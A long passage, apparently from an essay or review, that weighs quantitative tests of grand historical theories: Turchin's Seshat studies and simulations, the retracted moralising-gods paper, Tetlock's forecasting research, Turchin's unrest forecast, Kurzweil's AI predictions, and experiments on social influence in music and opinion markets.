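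War is also hard to measure. The team tried to record the severity of wars directly but could not find enough information, so it used military technology as a substitute. Severity and technology were closely correlated in the polities with good records. Iron and cavalry spread across Eurasia at nearly the same time, and the regression could not separate their effects. Their estimated effects may also include those of any unmeasured innovation that spread with them.

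Reverse causation is less of a concern here than usual. Stateless people on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare, so large states can hardly have caused it. *Rise of the war machines*, another study based on Seshat, found that military technology depended on world population, iron, horses and links between regions, and that the size and government of individual states played no major role. This supports the claim that weapons influenced states. It also means that military technology is not an ultimate cause, because its progress depended on other things, including the growth of the world's population.

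In *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025), Turchin nevertheless gives the main role to competition between societies. He argues that it pushed them to grow and to develop better institutions, because badly organised societies lost. His account treats farming as the condition that made large societies possible and competition as the driving cause. This is a natural way to explain the change, much as people blame a fire on a short circuit and take the flammable material for granted.

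The equation for scale doesn't settle whether competition deserves this place. Iron and cavalry have the largest effect by the standardised measure that Turchin and his co-authors use, which depends on how much each factor varies in the sample. But over the whole range of each variable, iron and cavalry add 0.32 to scale in a century, while farming adds 0.40. Of that, 0.30 comes from raising yields from nothing to three tonnes per hectare, and 0.10 from a 5,000-year history of farming. Because scale is a logarithm, these additions multiply a state's actual size, so an empire's population can't be divided into a part due to farming and a part due to war.

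### Simulating empires

In a simulation published in 2013, Turchin and three co-authors had already tried to show how war could produce large states. *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (Madge, Colavizza and colleagues, 2019) describes how the simulation works and reports an attempt to reproduce it.

The simulation divides Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres across and runs from 1500 BC to AD 1500 in two-year steps. Each farming square begins as an independent polity. Neighbours attack one another at random, and the winner depends on size and on "ultrasocial" traits, institutions that help large groups cooperate. Polities rarely gain these traits and easily lose them. Military technology starts next to the steppes and spreads outwards. Where it is present, a conquered square is more likely to adopt the winner's traits, which makes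 large states more stable.

Turchin and his co-authors compared how often each square belonged to a large state in the simulation and in history. Their model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation. Without mountains and other differences in elevation, it accounted for 48 per cent, and when they placed military technology at random, the model had no predictive value. They had adjusted the model's settings to fit the historical map, so the 65 per cent partly reflects that fitting. But the failure of the random version suggests that the location of the steppes matters.

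Madge and colleagues rebuilt the simulation, got similar maps, and then compared it with evidence that its designers had not used. Places that often belonged to simulated empires also tended to have large urban populations. This match was closest in the fifteenth century, when the model accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. The match with recorded battles was much weaker, even within Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. The simulation could not reproduce the size, shape or lifetime of actual empires. Each simulated state has at least a 5 per cent chance of breaking up at every two-year step, so it has less than an 8 per cent chance of surviving a century intact.

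Madge and his co-authors also let polities prefer to attack weaker neighbours, which is surely closer to how rulers behave. The fit became much worse, falling from 66, 66 and 49 per cent in the model's three 1,000-year periods to 22, 39 and 26 per cent. Large states spread almost everywhere, and it no longer mattered much where military technology began. The support for the steppe theory therefore depends on the unrealistic assumption that polities attack their neighbours at random. A defender could reply that Turchin's team chose the other settings to suit random attacks, and that a more realistic version might do well with different settings. Someone would have to build and test that version.

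### Grain and taxes

*State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) used descriptions of 868 cultures from the Ethnographic Atlas, a collection older than Seshat. It counted cultures as states if they had at least three levels of authority above the local community.

Most of these descriptions don't include a long series of dates, so Opie and Atkinson worked out the order of events from a family tree of the world's languages. If two closely related cultures both grow grain but only one is a state, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor grew grain and the state came later. Opie and Atkinson applied this reasoning to a thousand possible trees and estimated how readily cultures gained or lost each trait. The method also avoids counting two related cultures as independent cases when both inherited the same trait.

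| Change | Rate without the other trait | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive farming makes a state more likely | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A state makes intensive farming more likely | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Grain makes a state more likely | 0 | 0.07 |
| A state makes grain more likely | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Grain makes taxation more likely | 0 | 0.09 |
| Taxation makes writing more likely | 0 | 0.06 |

Opie and Atkinson conclude that intensive farming was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. Intensive farming doubled the rate at which states arose, which gives some support to the old theory that surpluses from intensive farming made states possible. But states increased the rate at which people adopted intensive farming about sixfold. The 2022 Seshat study is consistent with this conclusion, because the only two-way influence it detected was between specialised government and crop yields.

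Grain farming seems to have come before the state. Opie and Atkinson's findings fit the political scientist James C. Scott's theory that grain mattered because rulers could tax it. Grain ripens above ground at a predictable time and keeps well, while a farmer can leave root crops in the soil until the tax collector has gone. Taxation seems to have encouraged writing, probably because officials needed records, but data on taxes existed for only 83 societies.

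The case for grain is weaker in tropical Africa. Fourteen of the states in the sample depended mainly on other crops, and most of these belonged to the Atlantic–Congo language family. If states never arise without grain, as the rate of zero implies, these states must have grown grain first and given it up later. This is possible, but Opie and Atkinson found no link between grain and states when they analysed the 241 Atlantic–Congo societies separately. Neighbours also borrow crops and institutions, which can make a trait look older in a language family than it is. The main results still held when the researchers assumed that the ancestors of the ten largest families had none of the traits.

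In the Seshat study, by contrast, grain had no consistent effect. Both findings may be right, because Opie and Atkinson studied what came before a society became a state, while Turchin's team studied what made societies of every size grow from one century to the next. Grain could help rulers found a state without helping a kingdom become an empire. If so, even "the rise of the state" is too broad an outcome to have one main cause.

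### A general drift with many exceptions

Individual societies can have very different histories even when a trend holds on average. Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, measured both the average trend and the individual histories in 25 Seshat areas between 3800 BC and AD 1800. They placed each society on two scales, size and capacity to process information. Their model divides each change into drift, the average movement from a given position, and a random part whose size can also depend on that position.

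Suppose, as an invented example, that a society's score rises by 0.1 per century on average, and the random part has a standard deviation of 0.3. The score then has about a 37 per cent chance of falling in any particular century. After 25 centuries the average rise is 2.5, but the random changes partly cancel out, so their combined standard deviation is only 1.5. The chance that the society is below its starting point is then about 5 per cent. A trend that is hard to see in one century can therefore be fairly reliable over 25.

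Bae and colleagues found a broad drift towards larger scale and more information processing, with wide variation around it. Societies varied more when they were small than when they were large. The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations of Latium, the area around Rome, starting from its position in 700 BC. The average simulation moved in the same direction as the real Latium, but individual simulations ended up far apart. Someone who knew the model in 700 BC could reasonably have expected growth in central Italy but could not have foreseen the Roman Empire.

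The drift is a trend in Popper's sense, and Bae and his co-authors do not claim to know what causes it. The random part includes every influence that the two scales leave out, such as a plague, a gifted general or a change in trade routes, so it does not prove that history contains pure chance.

### The moralising gods paper

The most serious failure of a Seshat study came from its treatment of missing data. In 2019 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods, who punish people for wrongdoing, appeared only after societies had reached about a million people. This contradicted the "Big Gods" theory, which holds that such beliefs helped societies grow by making strangers more trustworthy.

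Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) found in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* that 490 of the 801 observations (61 per cent) contained no information on whether people believed in moralizing gods. Whitehouse's team had treated all of these blanks as known absences without saying so in their paper. Only one of the twelve regions in the main test had any recorded absence before the gods first appeared.

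This mistake makes beliefs appear to start later than they did. Historians learn about ancient beliefs mainly from writing, and large societies are more likely to write. Suppose people in a region believe in a punishing god for ten centuries before anyone there can write. If researchers count those ten blank centuries as absences, the belief seems to begin when writing does, after the society has grown. Hawaii is a likely example. The data date the first moralising gods there to the arrival of Europeans, who wrote the beliefs down, although studies of Polynesian religion suggest that the beliefs were older.

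When Beheim and colleagues left out the blanks or handled them by standard methods, the result reversed and moralising gods came before the growth in complexity. Moving the first appearance of the gods back by only one century also reversed the original comparison of growth before and after. Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021. Retraction Watch reported that the team's own reanalysis had weakened the paper's conclusions.

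After the retraction, the team published a corrected and extended version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, and maintained that the main findings had not changed much. A member of the team also argued, in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, that the critics had mishandled cases in which conquest or contact spread the gods from societies that were already complex. Such cases are hard to interpret because when an empire annexes a small region, Seshat records a huge rise in scale and perhaps a new god in the same century, without showing whether either caused the other. But when Beheim and his co-authors removed the regions where conquerors or missionaries had brought the gods, the remaining six regions showed no clear difference between growth before and after the gods appeared.

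Several of the critics had helped develop the Big Gods theory, so they too had a stake in the result. The 2022 study found no consistent effect of moralising religion on growth, which counts against that theory, but it also had to estimate missing values. The evidence does not yet establish whether moralising religion or growth usually came first. The critics could find the mistake only because Whitehouse's team had published its data and code. Nobody could have checked Toynbee's judgements in the same way.

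### The dispute over cliodynamics

The retraction matters beyond religion because much of the field depends on the same people and data. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed 127 works on cliodynamics and found that Turchin was an author of about 35 per cent and that 30 per cent used or discussed Seshat. Agreement between studies is weaker evidence if they share coding decisions. Opie and Atkinson's work is especially useful because it uses other data and a different method.

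The same review describes broader objections from historians. Olivier Hekster argues that coincidence limits the search for regularities, and that what looks regular depends on the scale at which one views history. The Egyptologist John Baines warns that comparisons that ignore local context can hide as much as they reveal. Others doubt that researchers can measure the important variables consistently. These objections are strongest where a yes-or-no answer covers very different institutions, and weakest for things like territory or the presence of iron.

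In 2026, scholars from archaeology, economics and the study of state origins published responses to Turchin's *The Great Holocene Transformation*. Some questioned whether patterns across many societies can support his causal conclusions. *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory* compares those conclusions with other databases, including a collection on chiefdoms at the University of Pittsburgh. It concludes that the cliodynamic data, despite their limitations, support the view that states arose by several routes and from many factors, whereas Turchin emphasizes competition.

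In *Toward a New Universal History?*, Scheidel (2026), a historian of the ancient world, is much more sympathetic. He thinks large databases could finally make a testable history of all humanity possible, and he blames historians for ignoring the work. He points out that a single dimension still captures 79 per cent of the variation in Turchin's newer sample of 536 polities, which many of his colleagues would consider impossible. But he thinks the theory has trouble explaining the Incas, who built a vast empire without horses or iron. Turchin's team had noted that the Incas had llamas to carry supplies, but Scheidel replies that llamas do little to explain such a large and diverse empire.

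Turchin's general answer to critics who stress accidents and individuals is that populations can behave regularly even when their members do not. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas reliably although its molecules move chaotically, and nobody rejects the physics of fluids because weather forecasts fail after a week or two.

He is right that unpredictable individuals do not rule out general laws, but there are far fewer societies than molecules. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent cases, so it practically vanishes in a litre of air, which contains more than 10<sup>22</sup> molecules. With 35 areas, it is still about a sixth as large as for a single area, and larger if neighbouring areas influence one another. Seshat can therefore support the claim that states tended to grow where farming was productive and cavalry had spread, but that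 tendency allows for an exception as large as the Inca Empire.

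## How forecasts from one big idea have scored

Forecasts test a theory more fairly than its fit with the past, as long as somebody writes them down precisely and checks them later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing this with political forecasts in the 1980s. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he was 30 and the most junior member of a committee that discussed Soviet intentions and American policy. He noticed that renowned experts contradicted one another and didn't change their minds in response to any counterargument.

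Over the next two decades, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that those who relied on one big idea forecast worse than those who combined many. He called the first group hedgehogs and the second foxes, terms he borrowed from Isaiah Berlin.

### How Tetlock collected and scored the forecasts

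In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, a typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's economic growth being below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent. Experts rated the likelihood of each answer from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. They answered questions both inside and outside their own fields, mostly about the next one to five years.

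The experts in the study probably made 28,000 or 29,000 forecasts, each consisting of two or three probabilities. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* counts some 28,000 forecasts, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) about 29,000. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) counts 82,361 forecasts, but *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* calls these "probability estimates", and an expert gave one estimate for each possible answer. If every question had three answers, 82,361 estimates would make about 27,450 forecasts. Some questions had only two, such as whether a president would still be in office on a certain date, so the number of forecasts is slightly higher.

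Tetlock scored these forecasts for calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. The experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they were 90 per cent sure of happened about 70 per cent of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

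Discrimination is the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. Suppose governments lose four of ten elections. A forecaster who gives every government a 40 per cent chance of losing is perfectly calibrated but has not distinguished between them. Another forecaster gives five governments an 80 per cent chance of losing, and four of them lose. She gives the other five no chance of losing, and they all survive. Her forecasts are equally well calibrated but much more useful.

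*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists the overall scores from Tetlock's book, on a scale where higher is better.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models using past values of several quantities | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Equal probability for every answer ("chance") | −0.01 |
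| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Recent frequencies, narrower comparison group | −0.025 |
| Recent frequencies, wider comparison group | −0.045 |

Foxes did slightly better than chance and hedgehogs slightly worse. The best statistical methods easily beat both, explaining 47 per cent of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20 per cent. But two methods that simply applied the frequencies of the recent past did no better than the hedgehogs. Extrapolation worked when it started from the particular case, such as one country's growth rate.

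The comparison with chance makes the experts look more ignorant than they were. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that the questions put experts at a disadvantage against random guessing. Tetlock avoided easy questions and offered only plausible answers, so no random guess could be as absurd as predicting that an economy would grow a millionfold. Berkeley undergraduates who answered some of the questions did far worse than the experts.

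### Why the hedgehogs did worse

An expert can do worse than chance just by being overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure of error, adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives each of three answers a probability of one third always scores 0.67. A forecaster who gives one answer 0.9 and the others 0.05 each scores 0.015 when right and 1.715 when wrong. If this second forecaster is right half the time, the average score is 0.865, which is worse than chance even though a random guess would be right only a third of the time. Forecasts this confident have to be right about 62 per cent of the time to beat chance.

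A hedgehog with a low score may therefore know a lot. But the hedgehogs in Tetlock's study did worse on both discrimination and calibration, so overconfidence was not their only problem.

Hedgehogs were also slow to change their minds. Tetlock asked some experts how likely an event was if their view of the world was right, and how likely if it was wrong. From their answers, he could calculate how far their confidence in that view should fall if the outcome surprised them. Foxes made 59 per cent of that change and hedgehogs 19 per cent. If confidence should have fallen by 30 percentage points, a typical fox would have lowered it by about 18 and a typical hedgehog by about 6. Some hedgehogs instead became more confident in their view.

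Hedgehogs forecast worse inside their own fields than outside them, while foxes forecast better. Perhaps an expert with a favourite theory uses the extra knowledge to find more reasons to believe it. Political extremism also made hedgehogs much less accurate but made little difference among foxes. Education, experience, access to secret information and being on the left or the right did not predict accuracy. The more famous experts were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

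These results are evidence about a style of thinking rather than any particular theory. Tetlock's hedgehogs included socialists, believers in free markets, environmental pessimists and technological optimists. Their ideas contradict one another, so most of them had to be wrong about many things even if one had the right theory. We can't tell from the group's low average score whether one did. But the low average does mean we should not trust a forecaster more for having one big idea, unless that idea has a good record of its own.

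### What hedgehogs can say for themselves

Hedgehogs whose forecasts failed often said the event had almost happened or would still happen. Others said they had made the right mistake, because a warning about a disaster is worth a few false alarms. Tetlock tried changing the scoring to allow for such excuses, but hedgehogs still scored worse than foxes under every adjustment. He also noticed that experts rarely allowed the "almost happened" excuse to rivals who had predicted something else.

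The hedgehogs' best defence is that they are sometimes right when almost everyone else is wrong. Tschoegl and Armstrong note that hedgehogs in the study "occasionally got things very right". A fox who gives every disaster a low probability will score well most of the time, but an investor or a defence ministry may care more about one unexpected crash or invasion than about a hundred ordinary years. However, people usually learn which hedgehog was right only afterwards. If twenty hedgehogs predict twenty different disasters and one happens, the hedgehog who predicted it may have been lucky.

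Adrian Tschoegl, who spent six years producing economic forecasts for fund managers in Tokyo, thought his clients used hedgehogs sensibly. They wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He and Armstrong suggest consulting four foxes, a pessimistic hedgehog and an optimistic one, then averaging the six forecasts and measuring how much they differ. A hedgehog who moves towards the consensus is no longer useful for showing the range of outcomes.

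Openness to many ideas also has a drawback. In another of Tetlock's exercises, experts considered whether Canada would break up, first as a single question and then as a set of detailed scenarios. The scenarios covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 1. The average total was 1.58, and for foxes it was 2.09. Each detailed story seemed plausible to the foxes, so they gave it too much weight. Even after they adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1, their forecasts were only as accurate as the hedgehogs'.

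The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs differently, arguing that they excel at conditional forecasts, such as how the economy would change after a big government stimulus. *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) discusses his claim. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the book and a later symposium had already considered all of Cochrane's defences. His point still deserves a proper test, because Popper thought that most scientific predictions were conditional too. A forecast of growth after a stimulus can be scored if the government adopts one. It is harder to test whether the stimulus caused the growth, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

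### Did the result hold up?

A much larger test found only a weak version of Tetlock's result. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency started a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 volunteers from the winning team, who spent two years forecasting 199 events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in the next few months. The volunteers had rated themselves beforehand on a scale from fox to hedgehog. The table shows how this rating and other measures correlated with their errors. A negative correlation means that people who scored higher on a measure tended to make smaller errors.

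| Measure | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts made per question | −0.49 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Test of pattern recognition | −0.23 |
| Two tests of political knowledge | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Being more of a hedgehog | 0.09 |

Volunteers who called themselves hedgehogs made slightly larger errors, as Tetlock would have expected. But the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and Mellers and colleagues did not count it as significant. They did count the correlation of −0.10 for open-minded thinking as significant, but the two correlations are so close in size that the difference in significance means little. Self-described foxes also did not revise their forecasts more often than hedgehogs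 did.

The strongest result in the table, the benefit of frequent revision, also needs careful interpretation because people who return to a question later usually have more news to go on. When Mellers and her co-authors looked only at each person's initial forecast, that benefit disappeared, but the benefits of intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork remained.

This doesn't refute Tetlock's earlier finding, which came from a longer questionnaire. The tournament used a single question in which people described themselves, and even that measure is unclear, because the published scores run from 1.9 to 6 although the question had only five possible answers. The tournament's forecasting questions were open for an average of 109 days. A grand theory of international politics is of little use in predicting whether a credit agency will downgrade Greece by November, so believing one may neither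 help nor hurt. Still, anyone who wants to pick good forecasters should look at their knowledge, training and record before asking whether they are foxes.

Some hedgehogs had complained that Tetlock's questions covered too few years for the deep trends to show. He had also asked a small number of people about longer periods, and by 2022 he could score their answers. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters judged which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and, in 1997 only, where borders would change.

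Specialists in nuclear weapons forecast their subject better than other forecasters did. Their average Brier score was 0.034, against 0.057 for the others, on a version where lower is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. They also beat a formula that used the true frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Accuracy on both subjects fell as the forecast period lengthened, but about two and a half times as fast for borders.

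Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. It also did not measure whether they were foxes or hedgehogs, so the complaint about short periods remains partly unanswered. The study does show that some long-range political forecasts can succeed, which is evidence against the view that history is too chaotic to forecast that far ahead. But the specialists succeeded by knowing about particular countries and weapons programmes, and there is no sign that they needed a general theory of history.

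Long periods also make some forecasts too easy. If an event has the same probability *f* every year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*T*</sup>

A financial crash with a 5 per cent chance each year has about a 92 per cent chance of happening within fifty years. A theorist who predicts a crash "sooner or later" will therefore probably be right, whatever cause they propose.

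### Why an average can beat the people in it

Tetlock found that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70 per cent of individual foxes. This happens because of a simple identity:

Squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

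Diversity is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their mean. Suppose the true value is 10 and three people forecast 6, 12 and 15. Their squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, which average 15. The mean forecast is 11, and the squared distances from it are 25, 1 and 16, so the diversity is 14. Subtracting the diversity from the average squared error gives 1, which is the squared error of the mean forecast.

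The identity always holds. Each person's error is the distance from their forecast to the mean forecast plus the distance from the mean to the truth. When we square this sum and average over everyone, the cross terms cancel because distances above the mean balance those below it, leaving diversity plus the squared error of the mean.

Since diversity cannot be negative, the mean forecast is never worse than the average forecaster by this measure, and it is better whenever people disagree. Hedgehogs gain more from averaging because they make larger mistakes in opposite directions. An optimist who expects a boom and a pessimist who expects a collapse may both be badly wrong, but their average may be close to the truth. Foxes gain less because they have already done some of this averaging themselves.

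But the identity does not guarantee that the mean beats the best forecaster. If the truth is 10 and the forecasts are 12, 15 and 18, the mean is 15 and has a squared error of 25, while the best forecast has a squared error of 4. All three forecasts are too high, and members of one school of thought often err in the same direction like this. Averaging the forecasts of ten Marxists or ten free-market economists may therefore reduce the error very little.

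More diversity does not always make the mean forecast more accurate. If a fourth person joins the original three and forecasts 31, diversity rises from 14 to 85.5, but average squared error rises from 15 to 121.5, so the squared error of the mean rises from 1 to 36. A new forecaster improves the mean only if they increase diversity by more than they increase average squared error.

The intelligence tournament confirmed that combining forecasts works in practice. According to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, the winning team's statistical methods for combining them improved accuracy by a further 35 per cent over simple averaging. In the long-range study, averaging helped most with 25-year forecasts, where individual forecasts contained the most random error.

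### Turchin's forecast of unrest

In a letter published in *Nature* in February 2010, Peter Turchin warned that political instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. He based the warning on structural-demographic theory, which attributes unrest to falling living standards, competition among too many would-be leaders, and weak state finances. He also pointed out that American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which suggested another peak around 2020.

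Turchin and the Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev assessed the forecast in 2020. Using an archive of political events reported in newspapers, they found that demonstrations and riots had increased sharply in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. That summer, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, the United States had some of the largest protests in its history. In January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress confirming an election result.

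Turchin deserves credit for making a forecast that could easily have been wrong. He named the places, the direction and the decade, so calm years would have counted against it. Few theorists in this field have taken that risk.

How much the success supports Turchin's theory depends on how surprising it was. He gave no probability, but suppose his theory implied a probability of 0.8 for growing unrest. Someone with no idea whether unrest would rise, fall or stay the same would give it a third. The outcome then multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 2.4, which would raise an initial probability of 50 per cent to about 71 per cent. But western countries had just been through a financial crisis, and many people expected unemployment and spending cuts to cause trouble. If we compare the theory instead with an observer who already gave growing unrest a probability of 0.6, the outcome multiplies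 the odds by only 1.3.

The fifty-year rhythm is even weaker evidence. It is based on only two intervals between three peaks, and the United States had no comparable peak around 1820. The rhythm also doesn't explain why unrest should rise in western Europe at the same time.

Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, reviewing the field independently, conclude that one forecast, however accurate, cannot validate a research programme. They also observe that researchers have applied structural-demographic theory much more often than they have tested it. A better test would cover many countries, give a probability for each, and include some where the theory predicts calm. The theory also has three main causes that act together, so its success does not show that a single principle can forecast well.

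### Kurzweil's dates for AI

Kurzweil's forecasts come much closer to relying on a single principle, his law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology improves exponentially. His main evidence is that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown exponentially for more than a century, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. This gives him a partial answer to Popper's warning about trends, because the trend has outlasted several of the technologies that sustained it.

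Assessments of Ray Kurzweil's accuracy differ widely. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and called 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded several well-known futurists in 2022, judged fewer than one in ten of Kurzweil's predictions accurate. Luu found that the futurists who did badly tended to apply one favourite idea to everything, while the more accurate ones knew their subjects in depth.

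Part of the disagreement comes from vague wording. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or millions. Old forecasts also rarely include probabilities, or a simple rival forecast to show how hard the question was. Without these, even an honest grader cannot tell how much skill the forecaster had.

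Some of Kurzweil's predictions were clear enough to be proven wrong. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected people to create most text by speaking to computers by 2009, and paper books to be rarely used by 2019. Neither happened. He also expected people to begin having relationships with artificial personalities by 2019. This was wrong at the time, but within a few years millions of people were using AI programs as companions.

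His most important prediction, from the same book, is that machines will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people will be unable to tell them from humans in conversation. He kept this date in his later books, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a demanding version of the test, with hours-long interviews, by the end of 2029. For years many specialists thought the date absurdly early. In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers typically gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by about 2061. That is a harder standard than the Turing test, but the gap between the forecasts is still large.

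As of December 2026, Kurzweil's date looks much better than the specialists' scepticism. In a 2025 experiment with five-minute text conversations, judges identified one language model as the human more often than they identified the actual person. AI systems now complete software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they have proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. They are still unreliable at much ordinary professional work, and nobody has yet won the bet with Kapor. But even if Kurzweil is off by several years, he will have been far closer than most specialists.

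The success supports Kurzweil's general expectation of rapid progress better than his account of how it would happen. He predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second. A graphics card at about that price reached roughly a thousandth of that speed in ordinary arithmetic, though it was faster at the simpler arithmetic that neural networks use. Companies made up the difference by spending billions of dollars on huge numbers of chips. Kurzweil also expected engineers to learn how intelligence works largely by scanning and copying the brain, but most of the progress came from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data.

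A defender can reply that the law never depended on a particular route, and that people find another when one is blocked, as happened with AI. But if any route counts as confirmation, defenders need to specify in advance which abilities will arrive on time. Forecasts based on the law had a good date for conversation but a bad one for the disappearance of paper books, which depended on readers, schools and publishers as well as computers.

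## Experiments on social outcomes and on how people judge explanations

Historians can observe only one run of history, but experimenters can start a small social process several times from the same point and see whether it ends the same way. Other experiments have tested why some explanations convince people more than others, which bears on why theories that forecast badly can still attract followers.

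### The music market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers. They could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads, so the worlds differed only in who happened to arrive and in what order.

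The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also differed more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment.

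The worlds diverged because of feedback. A song that got a few extra downloads early on, partly by luck, looked popular, so more people tried it and some of them downloaded it too. But quality, measured by a song's success among the independent visitors, limited the effect of luck. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while the others could have almost any level of success.

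Someone who knew the mechanism could therefore have predicted that the market would become more unequal, but not which songs would benefit. More information about the songs or the visitors would not have removed this uncertainty, because every world had the same songs and the groups of visitors were indistinguishable.

### Parties that changed sides

Macy, Deri and colleagues did something similar with politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019). In two experiments, they asked 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with statements on 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. Participants in eight worlds could see which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far, while those in two others could not.

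In the first experiment, the gap between the parties averaged about 10 percentage points without this information and between 21 and 29 points with it. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. In one world, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character while Republicans opposed it, and in four others the parties took the opposite sides.

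Opinions on different issues also combined differently from one world to another. In one world, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to doubt that life would be better in a hundred years, while in another they tended to expect that it would be. On average, the correlations between issues in one world explained only 3 per cent of the variation in those correlations in another. A political scientist who could observe only one world could easily have found an explanation that fitted it, such as a general fear of the future in the first or confidence that governments can improve things in the second.

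The positions of the first ten people to respond predicted the later split between the parties fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. The parties' leanings in the worlds without influence were a weaker predictor, with a correlation that the paper gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

In the second experiment, participants could win $100 by predicting which party would agree with each statement. This fairly small change in the task reversed the earlier result, making prior leanings matter more than luck. Prior leanings had a correlation of 0.69 with the outcome, compared with 0.42 for the first ten responses. The task seems to have made participants think about the issue and pay less attention to earlier answers.

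### When a false start corrects itself

The main challenge to these results is *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), which reanalysed the music market and found that the worlds were becoming more alike. In the first experiment, the correlation between a song's rank in a world and its rank among independent visitors rose from between 0.57 and 0.69 for the first half of the downloads to between 0.73 and 0.81 for the second half. The correlation would have been about 0.79 if visitors had ignored popularity. In the second experiment, it rose in seven of the eight worlds. Van de Rijt accepts that the size of a song's success was unpredictable, but thinks better songs would usually have ended up ahead of worse ones.

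Van de Rijt also studied the experiment in *Leading the Herd astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), in which the researchers turned a music chart upside down so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most popular. The experiment had 12,207 participants, and most songs' false popularity became at least partly real. But when van de Rijt compared pairs of songs that had swapped places, the worse song's advantage always shrank.

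In his own experiment, about 3,500 people chose between two options on seven questions, mostly about matters of taste such as wallpaper and modern art. They saw counts of earlier choices, which at first showed about 93 per cent for the less attractive option. The first hundred people chose that option about half the time, but by the end it had lost its majority on all seven questions.

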